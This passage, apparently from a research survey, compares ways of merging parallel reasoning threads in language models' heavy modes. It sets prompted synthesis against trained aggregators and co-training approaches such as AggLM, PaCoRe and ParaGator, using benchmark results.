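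A system can also select an answer through repeated self-checks. In Meng and Zhang's own system, an orchestrating model can request a new solution, have a worker compare existing ones, or propose one as final. Each proposal goes to a fresh copy of the model, instructed to assume that the solution is wrong and look for a counterexample. If the copy finds no fault, the system returns the solution. Otherwise, the copy's corrected version joins the pool and the search continues, for up to five proposals.

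This system scored 60.7% with Gemma, 50.0% with GPT-OSS and 75.3% with DeepSeek, so it was clearly better than one-call synthesis only with DeepSeek. Self-checking without rival solutions can even lower scores. On programming problems, repeated self-criticism reduced GPT-OSS-120B's score from 86.7% to 73.3%.

### Synthesis and the context window

Prompted synthesis works for any kind of answer, and the aggregator can side with a minority or combine parts of several threads.

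The main practical limit is length, because a research agent's thread can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and even a few threads may not fit into one context window. Lee and colleagues compared three ways around this: giving the aggregator only the final answers, giving it a summary of every thread, or having it start from the final answers and use simple tools to search the threads and open passages.

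With GLM-4.7-Flash, these methods scored 42.6, 41.2 and 47.9 on average. Summaries helped on questions with short factual answers but lost too much detail on long reports. They also added 41% to the cost of the eight threads, compared with 3.7% for reading final answers and 5.7% for searching. Lee and colleagues used only off-the-shelf models, and searching had the highest average for all three models. Using the stronger MiniMax-M2.5 to merge GLM-4.7-Flash's threads generally improved the results. Changing the merging model is easy with a prompt, whereas a specially trained aggregator might need retraining.

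### Two Chinese heavy modes

Two Chinese developers have described their heavy modes in more detail than OpenAI or Google have. Moonshot AI wrote in a footnote to its 2025 launch post for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking that heavy mode "first rolls out eight trajectories simultaneously, then reflectively aggregates all outputs". In this report's terms, that is eight threads followed by what sounds like synthesis.

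NVIDIA's developer page *kimi-k2-thinking* (2025) reports that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and 51.0% in heavy mode. On the Harvard-MIT contest, where it had less room to improve, its score rose from 95.1% to 97.5%.

Moonshot does not say whether it trained the merging. NVIDIA's page calls the model "end-to-end trained", but the phrase refers to mixing reasoning with tool use. Outside researchers have produced gains of this kind with a prompt. Wang, Guo and colleagues used their own prompt to merge eight of Kimi K2 Thinking's threads, without tools, and raised its score on the Harvard-MIT contest from 87.5% to 93.3%. Moonshot therefore may not have needed to train the merging, although it could still have done so.

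Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch is a smaller open model for long web research. As it works, an agent can keep rewriting a short report that serves as its memory, instead of carrying its whole history. In heavy mode, several agents research the same question separately, and a synthesis model reads their final reports and answers. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the full histories of just two or three agents could overflow the context window.

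Heavy mode raised the model's score from 32.9% to 38.3% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 43.4% to 58.3% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The reinforcement learning that Alibaba describes rewards the outcomes of single runs but not merged answers. However, Alibaba had already taught the model to write these reports by having it imitate examples, so Heavy mode relies on a skill the model learned for managing its own memory.

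Tongyi's results also show how often a simple aggregator can miss correct answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, at least one of three ordinary runs was right on 45.9% of the questions, while heavy mode was right on 38.3%. Alibaba does not say how many agents heavy mode uses, but if it uses three or more, the synthesis model probably received a correct answer on many questions that it got wrong. On BrowseComp the difference was much smaller, 59.6% against 58.3%.

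### HeavySkill

Wang, Guo and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Meituan, published the broadest test of prompted synthesis in May 2026. They wanted to reproduce heavy modes without training anything. Their pipeline has two stages:

1. A model writes 8 or 16 threads for the same question.
2. A program shortens the threads to fit the context window, shuffles them so that their order does not bias the result, and puts them into a prompt. A model, by default the same one, then compares the threads and writes an answer.

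According to the prompt, agreement among most threads is only a hint, because very few of them, or none, may have the right answer. The model may solve the problem independently only if it concludes that every thread is wrong. The researchers also wrote the procedure as a text file that programming agents such as Claude Code can follow, and they report that the same file works in different agent systems without changes. The scores below come from the scripted pipeline.

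They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro and ten open-weight models. For each question they generated four merged answers and averaged their accuracy. On four mathematics and science tests, synthesis beat the average thread for every model. It usually, but not always, beat voting too, as these selected results (in percent) show. BeyondAIME is a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

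| Model and test | Threads | Average thread | Voting | Synthesis | At least one thread right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, BeyondAIME | 16 | 70.1 | 73.0 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BeyondAIME | 8 | 83.1 | 83.0 | 92.0 | 96.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Harvard-MIT | 16 | 76.1 | 90.0 | 85.0 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, Harvard-MIT | 8 | 58.8 | 73.3 | 60.8 | 83.3 |

The strongest models gained most over voting. The two smaller open models would have done better with simple voting, and Qwen3-32B lost almost all of the gain that voting would have given it. The Harvard-MIT contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points, but a gap of 12.5 points is hard to attribute to chance.

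Outside mathematics and science, the benefit was much smaller. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the scores of the five models tested changed by between −0.5 and +2.5 points. GPT-OSS-20B did not improve, as its merged answers averaged 69.2% against a baseline of 69.7%. Wang, Guo and colleagues report a rise to 85.5% in their text, but their results table gives that figure as the share of problems on which at least one of four merged answers was right. On Arena-Hard, which measures the quality of open-ended chat, all five models did slightly worse.

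The researchers also tested when synthesis can overturn a majority by having a 7-billion-parameter model answer 10,000 questions 16 times each and then merge its own threads. Where fewer than half of the threads were right, the model still produced the right answer on more than 500 questions and failed on about 1,400. It kept the right answer over 98% of the time when more than half were right, getting about 30 of those questions wrong.

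Another experiment suggests that merging answers is a somewhat different skill from solving problems. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solves few competition problems by itself, but when it merged the 7-billion-parameter model's threads, the result was better than that model's average thread. This supports the idea that a general ability to follow instructions and compare texts is enough for merging.

Repeatedly feeding the merged answers back raised average accuracy over four rounds but lowered the share of questions with at least one correct merged answer, perhaps because early mistakes carried over into later rounds.

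Finally, Wang, Guo and colleagues tried training the merging with reinforcement learning. They reused the stored threads of the 7-billion-parameter model, kept questions on which at most 62.5% of the threads were right, and rewarded the model for a correct merged answer. Because the threads were stored text, this was aggregator-only training. Accuracy improved by about 10% within 100 steps. Training stayed stable with eight threads in the prompt, but with 16 the model's output lost its variety soon afterwards, which the researchers blame mainly on the model's limited context length. The project was built to show how well prompting works, but a short training run still gave a clear improvement, at least for a small model.

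### Answers that nobody can count

*KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that Databricks, a data and AI company, trained to answer business questions that call for lists or reports. Starting from the open model GLM 4.5 Air, Databricks used reinforcement learning to improve how the agent searches, compresses its history when the context fills up, and writes its answer. Databricks trained all three on the score of the final answer, so the training was end to end, but only within a single thread.

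Databricks did not include merging in this training. For harder questions, it runs the agent several times, then prompts the same model to produce one answer from the short final answers, without their working. The model can also search again while merging. Across six test sets, the average score rose from 58.9 with one thread to 64.1 with three, 67.5 with ten and 68.1 with 20. The system matched Claude Opus 4.6 with ten threads, and gains shrank after about 15. GLM 4.5 Air, which had none of this reinforcement learning, also improved when Databricks merged its threads this way.

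On a set of questions about internal company notes, the merged answer was better than all five of its threads 23.7% of the time. Aggarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that their model could not build correct solutions from incorrect ones. The difference is probably due to the tasks. Databricks gives credit for each correct fact, so an aggregator can beat every thread by combining facts that different threads found, whereas a mathematics problem usually has a single answer that is right or wrong.

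Databricks also tested selecting among answers. It trained a small model to predict whether an unfinished search would succeed, and used it to steer a version of the agent specialised in finding hard-to-locate facts. It then used the model's scores to weight a vote among the answers. This reached 70.4% on that kind of fact-finding, slightly above the 69.5% that the general agent reached with 20 threads and prompted merging. Weighted voting also beat returning the single highest-scoring answer. But voting only works when a program can match the answers, so prompted merging was more general.

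### When a program can check the answer

For some tasks, a program can score any attempt exactly, for example by timing a piece of software or checking a formal proof. The aggregator then only has to return the highest-scoring attempt, so there is nothing in it to train. Wang, Chen and colleagues studied how best to use a fixed number of agents for such tasks in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (November 2026).

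The researchers tested an untrained arrangement of agents, all running a 27-billion-parameter open model, on 12 long tasks. The agents worked for 12 hours, either alone or in teams of ten that shared a message forum, so the teams were independent of each other but their members were not. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and its score was 27% higher on average. On a task of formalising a mathematical proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0. A single team of 100 agents did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it.

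They explain this with a simple model. If the scores of teams of size $k$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, a budget of $B$ agents buys $B/k$ teams, and the expected best score is roughly

$$V_k(B) \approx \mu_k + \sigma_k \sqrt{2 \ln (B/k)}$$

Separate agents give many attempts but a low mean score. One large team has a higher mean but makes only one attempt, so the second term is zero. Small teams raise the mean and still leave several attempts to choose from. The second term grows so slowly with the number of attempts that cutting 100 attempts to ten loses little. The model correctly predicted which arrangement would win on 9 of the 12 tasks, and it did worst where the scores were far from a bell curve.

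This supports the view for tasks with an automatic checker, because developers gain more from better attempts than from a better aggregator on those tasks. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such checker. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without one, picking the best team would become a separate problem.

### Can an untrained model read rival solutions?

The most serious objection to prompted synthesis is that a model trained only to answer bare questions has never learned to read competing solutions. StepFun's researchers, as described earlier, saw untrained models ignore the threads and start again. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, found instead that the model relies on the threads too much.

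Farmanfarmaian tested an untrained 4-billion-parameter model on 60 competition problems. In one condition the model merged four earlier solutions, and in the other it solved the problem from scratch with the same output limit. The results depended on how many of the four solutions were right.

| Correct solutions among the four | Merging | Solving afresh | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
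| Exactly one | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

When all four solutions were wrong, reading them lowered the model's score by 12 points. It wrote about 1,700 tokens on average, compared with 8,300 when it started afresh. On one of the two contests, 84.5% of its wrong answers repeated an answer it had just read, compared with a 37.1% overlap when it had not seen the solutions. When at least two were right, merging helped a great deal, but a vote, which needs no extra generation, did at least as well. The differences between merging and voting in the last row, and between merging and solving afresh in the middle row, were not statistically significant. Hamid and colleagues want training to correct the model's behaviour when all four are wrong, so that it learns to recognise when no thread is promising and makes a fresh attempt.

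Defenders of prompting can reply that the model was very small and saw solutions cut off at their first answer. Farmanfarmaian makes no claim about larger models, and in Wang, Guo and colleagues' tests the strongest models merged well. Unrelated solutions lowered the score by about 16 points, more than wrong ones did, so part of the problem may be a general weakness with long prompts that better models won't have. A developer could also combine methods, using a vote when the threads agree and a fresh attempt when their answers vary widely. Agreement is an imperfect signal, though, because threads can make the same error.

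The reply is convincing for strong models on mathematics, but it does not rule out a benefit from training. KARL is a useful comparison because compressing a long history is similar to an aggregator's job, in that the model must read a lot of text and keep what matters. When Databricks used the original GLM 4.5 Air for searching but a trained version for compressing, accuracy on one test rose from 44% to 54%. Training a model to merge answers might bring a similar improvement.

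Closed models are also difficult to use as evidence. Wang, Guo and colleagues call their method training-free, meaning that they trained nothing themselves. But the developer may already have trained the model to merge answers, as with OpenAI's Pro modes, so a prompt's success on GPT-5 Thinking does not show how the model learned to merge them.

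## The view that only the merging step is trained

The short training run in *HEAVYSKILL* made a small model better at merging. Some developers use aggregator-only training, which trains only the merging step and treats the threads as fixed input.

One argument for training the merging step is that merging is a separate skill. An aggregator has to find where several solutions diverge, work out which of them went wrong, and sometimes overrule most of them. A model trained only on bare problems never practises this. The practice is also easy to arrange, because a program can grade a merged answer to a mathematics problem as it would a single answer, and one stored batch of threads can supply many exercises.

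Freezing the threads also makes credit assignment easier. When the aggregator writes eight answers from the same five threads, any difference in reward comes from what the aggregator wrote. If the threads kept changing during training, the aggregator would also have to adapt to those changes.

Some evidence suggests that merging can improve separately from the threads. Lee and colleagues had a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.5, merge eight threads from GLM-4.7-Flash. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches, the merged answers beat an oracle that picked the best of the eight threads. But a stronger model is better at most things, so this result doesn't isolate skill in merging.

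### LongCat's summary model

The main example among released models is Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, published with open weights in January 2026. It has 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of which are active for each token. In the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), Meituan complains that other developers have disclosed little about how their heavy modes work, and describes its own as having two stages.

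First, a thinking model writes several threads in parallel. Meituan's chat product uses eight, according to the launch text reproduced in *flash thinking*. A summary model then compares the results and writes the final response. It can adopt one of the answers or refine them into a new one. The output can go back into the summary model for further rounds, according to Meituan's *LongCat HeavyMode Summary*, the model card for the summary weights.

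The summary model receives earlier messages in the conversation and the answer part of each thread, but not the reasoning that led to each answer. For a mathematics problem, the answer part is usually a short written solution rather than a bare number, so the summary model can still check some of the steps. Meituan makes it write in the same style and format as an ordinary answer so that the software can add the response to the conversation history and continue the conversation.

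Meituan then added a reinforcement learning stage "specifically tailored to the summary phase". *LongCat Flash Thinking 2601*, the introduction that accompanies the model's files, says the purpose was to train the ability to summarise. OpenAI and Google have published nothing nearly as direct about merging.

The released files fit this account. Meituan lists LongCat-HeavyMode-Summary as a separate set of weights with 562 billion parameters, the same size as the main model. It is probably a copy of the main model with extra training in merging. If so, that training did not change the threads the main model produces. Meituan also says that a single set of weights can both produce the threads and merge them.

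Meituan does not specify the reward, where the threads for this stage came from, or which tokens it trained on. The most natural reading is that it trained only the aggregator, because the stage was for the summary phase and produced separate summary weights. End-to-end training can also use two sets of weights, but it would have required training the thinking model on the summary's reward, and nothing in Meituan's description suggests that it did this.

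Heavy mode scored higher on every test for which Meituan reports both settings. The scores are percentages, and on the mathematics tests the model could run code.

| Test | Single thread | Heavy mode |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (American high-school mathematics) | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Harvard-MIT mathematics contest, 2025 | 93.4 | 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad problems) | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| AMO-Bench, English (Meituan's own olympiad-level set) | 61.6 | 66.0 |
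| AMO-Bench, Chinese | 56.8 | 67.5 |
| GPQA | 80.5 | 85.2 |

These scores do not isolate the effect of the extra stage. Heavy mode uses several times as much computation as a single thread, and Meituan did not publish results for a summary model without the extra training. Prompting alone can produce gains of this size, as GPT-5 Thinking's results on BeyondAIME showed. Meituan reports that its heavy mode consistently beats voting, by a margin that grows with computation, but it gives no figures.

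Training before the extra stage had also covered similar skills. Meituan had added rival options at decision points in the training data and trained the model to choose among them. During the main reinforcement learning, it sometimes had the model judge whether its own solutions were correct. LongCat might therefore have merged answers fairly well without any training on merging.

The design may have changed since then. Meituan presented a much larger successor on 30 June 2026, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Meituan Open Sources LongCat 2.0* (2026).

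### Learning when the majority is wrong

Zhao and colleagues made the comparison that is missing for LongCat, though with a far smaller model. Their aggregator, AggLM, started as a copy of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The original Qwen3-1.7B wrote 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers divided each problem's solutions into sets of eight. AggLM read one set at a time and received a reward of 1 if its merged answer was correct and 0 if not.

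Zhao and colleagues trained the aggregator on a mix of easy and hard sets of answers. A set is easy if its most common answer is right, and hard otherwise. The aggregator can get the full reward on easy sets by copying the most common answer, so it learns little beyond how to take a vote. It rarely gets any reward on hard sets, so it has little to learn from there either. The mix included all the hard sets and half as many easy ones, for a total of 446,220 exercises.

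The mix of easy and hard sets in training clearly affected the aggregator's score on AIME 2025. The untrained model scored 44.9%. Training raised this to 46.1% with hard sets alone, 46.7% with every easy set included (2.7 easy sets for each hard one), and 50.0% with the chosen mix, so a poor mix lost most of the benefit of training. The exact proportion mattered less, and adding anywhere from 5% to 50% as many easy sets as hard ones worked well.

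Hard sets matter because an aggregator can beat a vote on them. AggLM beat voting by the most when the eight threads disagreed most, and did about as well as voting when most of them agreed. The table gives AggLM's results, in percent, for eight threads written by Qwen3-1.7B.

| Test | Average thread | Voting | Prompted merging | AggLM | At least one thread right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.9 | 67.9 | 63.6 | 70.7 | 76.5 |
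| AIME 2025 | 35.7 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| Harvard-MIT 2024 | 22.5 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Harvard-MIT 2025 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 32.1 | 44.3 |

Prompted merging and AggLM use the same model and instruction, so the gap of four to seven points between them is good evidence that the training helps. Each test has only 30 problems, but the researchers averaged results over 16 sets of threads per problem, and AggLM scored higher on all four tests.

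They also checked whether AggLM had improved simply because it saw more mathematics. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B to solve the same problems directly, its average on AIME 2025 rose only from 35.7% to 37.2%. Training on merging answers to those problems helped much more.

AggLM also beat voting on threads from the larger Qwen3-8B, which it had not seen in training. When it merged eight of these threads, it scored 79.7% on AIME 2025, against 78.7% for voting, and 53.0% on the 2024 Harvard-MIT contest, against 44.6%. A developer could therefore improve the model that writes the threads without immediately retraining the aggregator. On AIME 2025, AggLM wrote about 3,200 tokens per merged answer, while a single thread took about 10,600, so merging added less than 4% to the tokens written for eight threads.

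The aggregator did not need to be a separate model. One model trained on both solving and merging scored 49.4% as an aggregator on AIME 2025, almost as much as the model trained only to merge. This shows on a small scale that one model can learn both tasks, a possibility that OpenAI's phrase "same underlying model" leaves open.

It is less clear how often AggLM combines ideas from different threads. The task in one geometry problem was to write an area as $a\sqrt{b}$ and give $a+b$. All eight solutions were wrong, with answers including 15, 28 and 508. AggLM found an area of $507\sqrt{3}$ and returned the correct answer, 510. Zhao and colleagues present this as a synthesis of useful strategies, but a model could have reached the same answer by solving the problem again without the eight solutions.

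### A small aggregator for a black-box model

Training an aggregator does not require access to the weights of the model that writes the threads. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained one using only another model's finished answers. A company could do the same with a model it can reach only through a paid API.

The Sample Set Aggregator comes in three sizes, from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. For each training question, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters generated five answers, and the aggregator read them in random order. The aggregator received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.05 for a wrong answer in the required format, and 0 otherwise.

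On five mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.5% with a single answer and 49.7% with voting over five answers. The smallest aggregator reached 54.7% and the largest 56.1%. At least one of the five answers was right 59.7% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter scoring model, trained on about 20 times as much data, reached 53.0%. An untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, prompted to pick the most consistent answer, averaged only 28.7%, far below the 45.5% for a single answer.

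However, the aggregator mainly learned to select one of the candidate answers. In an error analysis on MATH, a set of competition problems, it answered 79.2% of the problems correctly, and on 75.6% of the problems it did so by copying a candidate's answer. In most of the other correct cases that Qi and colleagues inspected across their tests, a candidate contained the right answer in a format that the grading software missed. The aggregator's written reasoning also shrank to almost nothing during training, and a version that wrote no reasoning did only slightly worse.

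This weakens the claim that training teaches a model to write a better solution than any it has read. For a very small model reading short answers, the useful skill seems to be recognising the right one. That skill had limits, since performance fell when the aggregator had to read 20 candidates.

Qi and colleagues also compared their method with reinforcement learning on the answering models themselves, which had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. At roughly equal computation per question, training the answering model did slightly better. But a single 3-billion-parameter aggregator worked with all three sizes, which avoided the need to train a 32-billion-parameter model.

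### Merging in repeated rounds

An aggregator that can read only a few threads at a time can still draw on many of them if the merging happens in rounds. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, borrow this idea from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly recombine them:

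1. A model writes N threads for the problem. In the main experiments, N is 16.
2. A program draws N random groups of K threads each, with K usually 4. The same thread can appear in several groups.
3. The model reads each group and writes one improved solution, and the N new solutions replace the old ones.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps, usually ten times in all, and returns one of the final solutions at random.

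In symbols, if $S_i^{(t)}$ is the $i$-th group in round $t$ and $x$ is the problem, the model with parameters $\theta$ writes the next solution as

$$\tau_i^{(t+1)} \sim p_\theta\big(\cdot \mid S_i^{(t)},\, x\big), \qquad |S_i^{(t)}| = K$$

Suppose 4 of 16 threads get the correct answer to the sum, 42. A random group of four contains at least one of them with probability $1 - \binom{12}{4}/\binom{16}{4}$, or about 73%. If the model always picked out a correct solution when its group contained one, the share of correct solutions would rise from 25% to about 73% in one round. In practice the model often misses it, so the improvement takes several rounds.

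The method works without training. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, it raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 43.9% for a single thread to 56.5% after one round and 73.2% after ten. Voting over 160 threads, about as many generations as the ten rounds use, reached 68.3%. The method also raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, from 37.8% to 59.3%. That was higher than the score of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, at about a tenth of the cost.

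Venkatraman and colleagues then trained the 4-billion-parameter model on two kinds of task. In one, the model received only a problem to solve, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the other, it also received four solutions the original model had written before training, and earned a reward for merging them into a correct answer. For comparison, they trained another copy on only the first kind of task.

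When both used the ten-round merging method, the copy given ordinary training on bare problems scored lower than the original model on four of five tests. The copy that had also practised merging beat the ordinarily trained copy on all five tests and beat the original on every test except AIME 2025. It also improved at programming, although none of its training problems involved programming.

This is probably the best argument against relying on a prompt for merging. A developer who makes a model better at solving problems can't assume that its merged answers will improve too. Venkatraman and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between training, where the model sees only the problem, and use, where it has to merge answers. But the same model produced the threads and merged them, so ordinary training changed both, and the threads may also have become less useful to merge.

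### PaCoRe and its stored conclusions

Hu and colleagues at StepFun trained the merging step for longer. PaCoRe learned to merge from a stored pool of 24 threads per training problem, and in each exercise the model read the conclusions of 16 to 24 of those threads.

They chose problems on which a vote would usually fail. For the first 250 rounds of training, they kept a mathematics problem only if at least one conclusion but fewer than nine in 24 were right, and they set a looser limit for programming problems. For the next 450 rounds, they dropped problems on which the partly trained model's merged answer was always right or always wrong.

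This does not necessarily contradict AggLM, which did poorly when trained on hard sets alone. Eight correct conclusions out of 24 can still be the largest group if the wrong ones are scattered, so Hu and colleagues' selection probably contained some sets that count as easy by AggLM's definition. Their second filter also removed problems too hard to yield any reward.

PaCoRe was far more computationally efficient than voting. On the 2025 Harvard-MIT contest, a vote over 256 threads from the starting model scored 84.7%, using about 12.4 million tokens per problem. PaCoRe scored 88.1% with four threads and one merging step, using about 243,000 tokens per problem. On LiveCodeBench, where voting is not possible, the starting model gained little from extra threads, while PaCoRe's score rose from 75.8% in its smallest setting to 78.2% in its largest.

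Some of this improvement may not come from learning to merge. Hu and colleagues used the same problems for ordinary reinforcement learning on a different model, and its LiveCodeBench score rose from 66.0% to 74.0%, so the problems were evidently good training material in themselves.

During training, PaCoRe also became more likely to answer correctly when every conclusion it read was wrong. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine synthesis. But a model that had become better at solving problems from scratch would show the same trend, so the result needs a comparison with solving from scratch, like Farmanfarmaian's.

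Stored threads can also require almost no extra computation. According to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, StepFun had already generated that model's stored attempts while measuring how hard each problem was.

### Parallel-Distill-Refine

A drawback of stored threads is that they come from an older version of the model than the one users will run. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, a study led by Meta, Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025) generate new threads during training. Their method, Parallel-Distill-Refine, writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a short summary and writes a refined solution from it. The summary can list points of agreement, contradictions and open questions, or contain the best few drafts.

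Madaan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of exercise. Half were ordinary problems with one long chain of reasoning. In the other half, the model wrote four drafts, two of them went into the summary, and the model received a reward for the refined solution. Madaan and colleagues write that the reward supervises the "end-to-end computation", but they describe optimising the model on the final solution and do not mention any update to the drafts.

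The gains from this training were modest. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored 67.5% on AIME 2024 with a single chain and 75.8% with Parallel-Distill-Refine. Mixed training raised the Parallel-Distill-Refine score to 79.2%. On AIME 2025, Parallel-Distill-Refine added 6.3 points and mixed training added another 1.7. When the researchers instead applied mixed training to the model that had already had ordinary reinforcement learning, the scores reached 80.8% on AIME 2024 and 70.4% on AIME 2025, but that model had more training in total.

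Across these systems, the reward for the merged answer reaches the following tokens.

| System | Source of the threads in merging exercises | Tokens updated by the merged answer's reward | Training of single threads alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | Not stated | Probably only the summary model's | None described for this stage |
| AggLM, main version | Unchanged Qwen3-1.7B | The aggregator's | None |
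| Sample Set Aggregator | Black-box model | The aggregator's | None |
| Recursive self-aggregation | Model as it was before training | The merged solution's | Yes, on their own correctness |
| PaCoRe | Stored pool from the starting model | The merging step's | None |
| Parallel-Distill-Refine | Fresh drafts | The refined solution's, as described | Yes, on their own correctness |

If individual threads are also trained on the correctness of their own answers, the recipe as a whole is co-training with separate rewards. It still fits this view in one important respect, because no thread is rewarded for helping the aggregator.

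### Can frozen threads be good enough?

The main objection is that a model trained this way writes each thread as if nothing else would read it. Hamid and colleagues argue that many such threads tend to end up making the same attempt. If all five threads set the sum up wrongly in the same way, even an excellent aggregator has little useful material to merge.

Several results above support this. Qi and colleagues' aggregator almost never recovered when no candidate was right. In Venkatraman and colleagues' experiments, average accuracy rose over the rounds towards a ceiling, the share of problems for which at least one solution in the population was right. When Madaan and colleagues put only wrong drafts into the summary, accuracy dropped sharply for both models they tested, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

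Threads may also leave out information the aggregator needs. LongCat's summary model and PaCoRe read only the end of each thread. A thread's answer would help more if it included any useful intermediate results the thread had proved and noted any doubtful steps, but training only the aggregator doesn't reward threads for doing this.

Defenders can answer that frozen threads have already been trained, and that a developer can make them more varied by sampling with more randomness, as Meituan does. Moonshot AI accepted a similar limit when it trained Kimi K2.5's lead agent and kept the subagents frozen.

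Improving the merging step alone could also still bring large gains. On AIME 2025, AggLM closed only about a quarter of the gap between voting and an oracle that picks the best thread. A better aggregator could have closed the rest without any change to the threads, which already contained the correct answers. Training the aggregator separately also has a practical benefit, since threads that a developer had trained to suit one aggregator might work less well with the next.

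This reply is strongest when the threads often contain a right answer that the aggregator misses. It is weaker for the hardest problems, where no thread is right and the aggregator must build a solution from fragments or start again. The researchers who froze the threads do not treat this as the final design. Hu and colleagues want to explore training the merging together with the messages that threads pass on, and Venkatraman and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning over their whole multi-round procedure.

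## The view that threads and merging are trained together

The researchers who froze the threads left open what would happen if the threads could learn too. A third view is that developers should train a heavy mode as one system, and that the leading laboratories may already do so. The main argument for this view is that training should match use. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each thread as if the user would read it. In a heavy mode, the thread goes only to the aggregator, and a failed thread with an unusual idea may help the aggregator more than another thread that repeats the usual attempt.

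### Why threads grow alike

Suppose a model knows two approaches to a type of problem. Approach A works on 60% of the problems and approach B works on the other 40%, but the model can't tell in advance which approach a problem needs. If the developer rewards each thread for being right, A gets more reward on average, so training pushes the model towards using A every time. If the model then runs five threads, they all fail on the same 40% of problems.

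If the model instead chose between A and B at random, a single thread would be right only 50% of the time. But at least one of five threads would be right on about 97% of the problems, so an aggregator that always recognised a correct solution would score 97%, compared with 60% if every thread used A. With a vote, the random mix would score 50% if the failed threads all gave the same wrong answer, which is worse than using A every time. The best mix of approaches therefore depends on the aggregator, which is the strongest reason to train the threads and the aggregator together.

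Real models do seem to narrow in this way. In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) write that language models start out with varied answers and that reinforcement learning quickly concentrates them on a few high-reward behaviours. *OPE* (2026) reports that in heavy modes, independently sampled threads increasingly repeat each other, so an extra thread adds little information. It has the model plan several outlines first and then write one thread for each. Reinforcement learning improves both the outlines and the threads, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. This suggests that a developer can also get variety from planning, without making a thread's reward depend on the merged answer.

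Aggarwal and colleagues tested the value of variety more directly, using Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, an open 4-billion-parameter model. They raised the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 for the threads but not for the aggregator. Averaged over three mathematics contests, the accuracy of a single thread barely changed (65.8% and 65.7%). The share of problems with at least one correct thread rose from 81.0% to 81.7%, and the accuracy of the merged answers rose from 74.1% to 75.2%. The differences are small, but the extra variety is the most likely explanation because the individual threads were no better.

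The aggregator should also be trained on the kind of threads it will merge in use, but stored threads come from an older version of the model. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), from ByteDance, gives a similar reason for training a whole pipeline of solving, checking and revising, although its method rewards each turn separately.

### ParaGator

The co-training method introduced earlier, which Aggarwal and colleagues call ParaGator, uses one model to write both the threads and the merged answer. It rewards the threads through pass@k and the merged answer for being correct. The model trains to merge using threads generated by its current version.

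Suppose $N_w$ of $N$ threads are wrong, and $\mu$ is the average pass@k over all groups of $k$ threads. The advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = 1 - \mu, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = 1 - \mu - \binom{N_w - 1}{k-1} \Big/ \binom{N-1}{k-1}$$

The fraction is the chance that a wrong thread's $k-1$ companions are all wrong as well.

The effect on variety is clearest on problems the model usually solves. If four of five threads are right and the reward is individual correctness, each right thread gets an advantage of +0.2 and the wrong one gets −0.8. Training then strongly discourages the wrong thread's output, including any unusual approach it took. Under pass@2, every pair of threads contains a right one, so $\mu = 1$ and all five advantages are zero, and the model keeps the unusual approach for problems where it might work.

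Pass@k also gives no signal when all five threads are wrong, because every group fails. One of the five might contain the idea that would let an aggregator solve the problem, but ParaGator has no way to reward that thread.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained on text, on 10,000 mathematics problems. The table gives its accuracy in percent, averaged over four sets of competition problems. In the "threads only" version, the model was prompted to merge but had no training in it.

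| What training updated | Reward for threads | Single thread | One round of merging | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 15.5 | 14.3 | 11.5 |
| Threads only | Own correctness | 24.9 | 26.5 | 28.1 |
| Aggregator only, on stored threads | None | 19.7 | 25.5 | 31.5 |
| Both | Own correctness | 24.9 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Both (ParaGator) | Pass@k | 26.2 | 30.3 | 34.0 |

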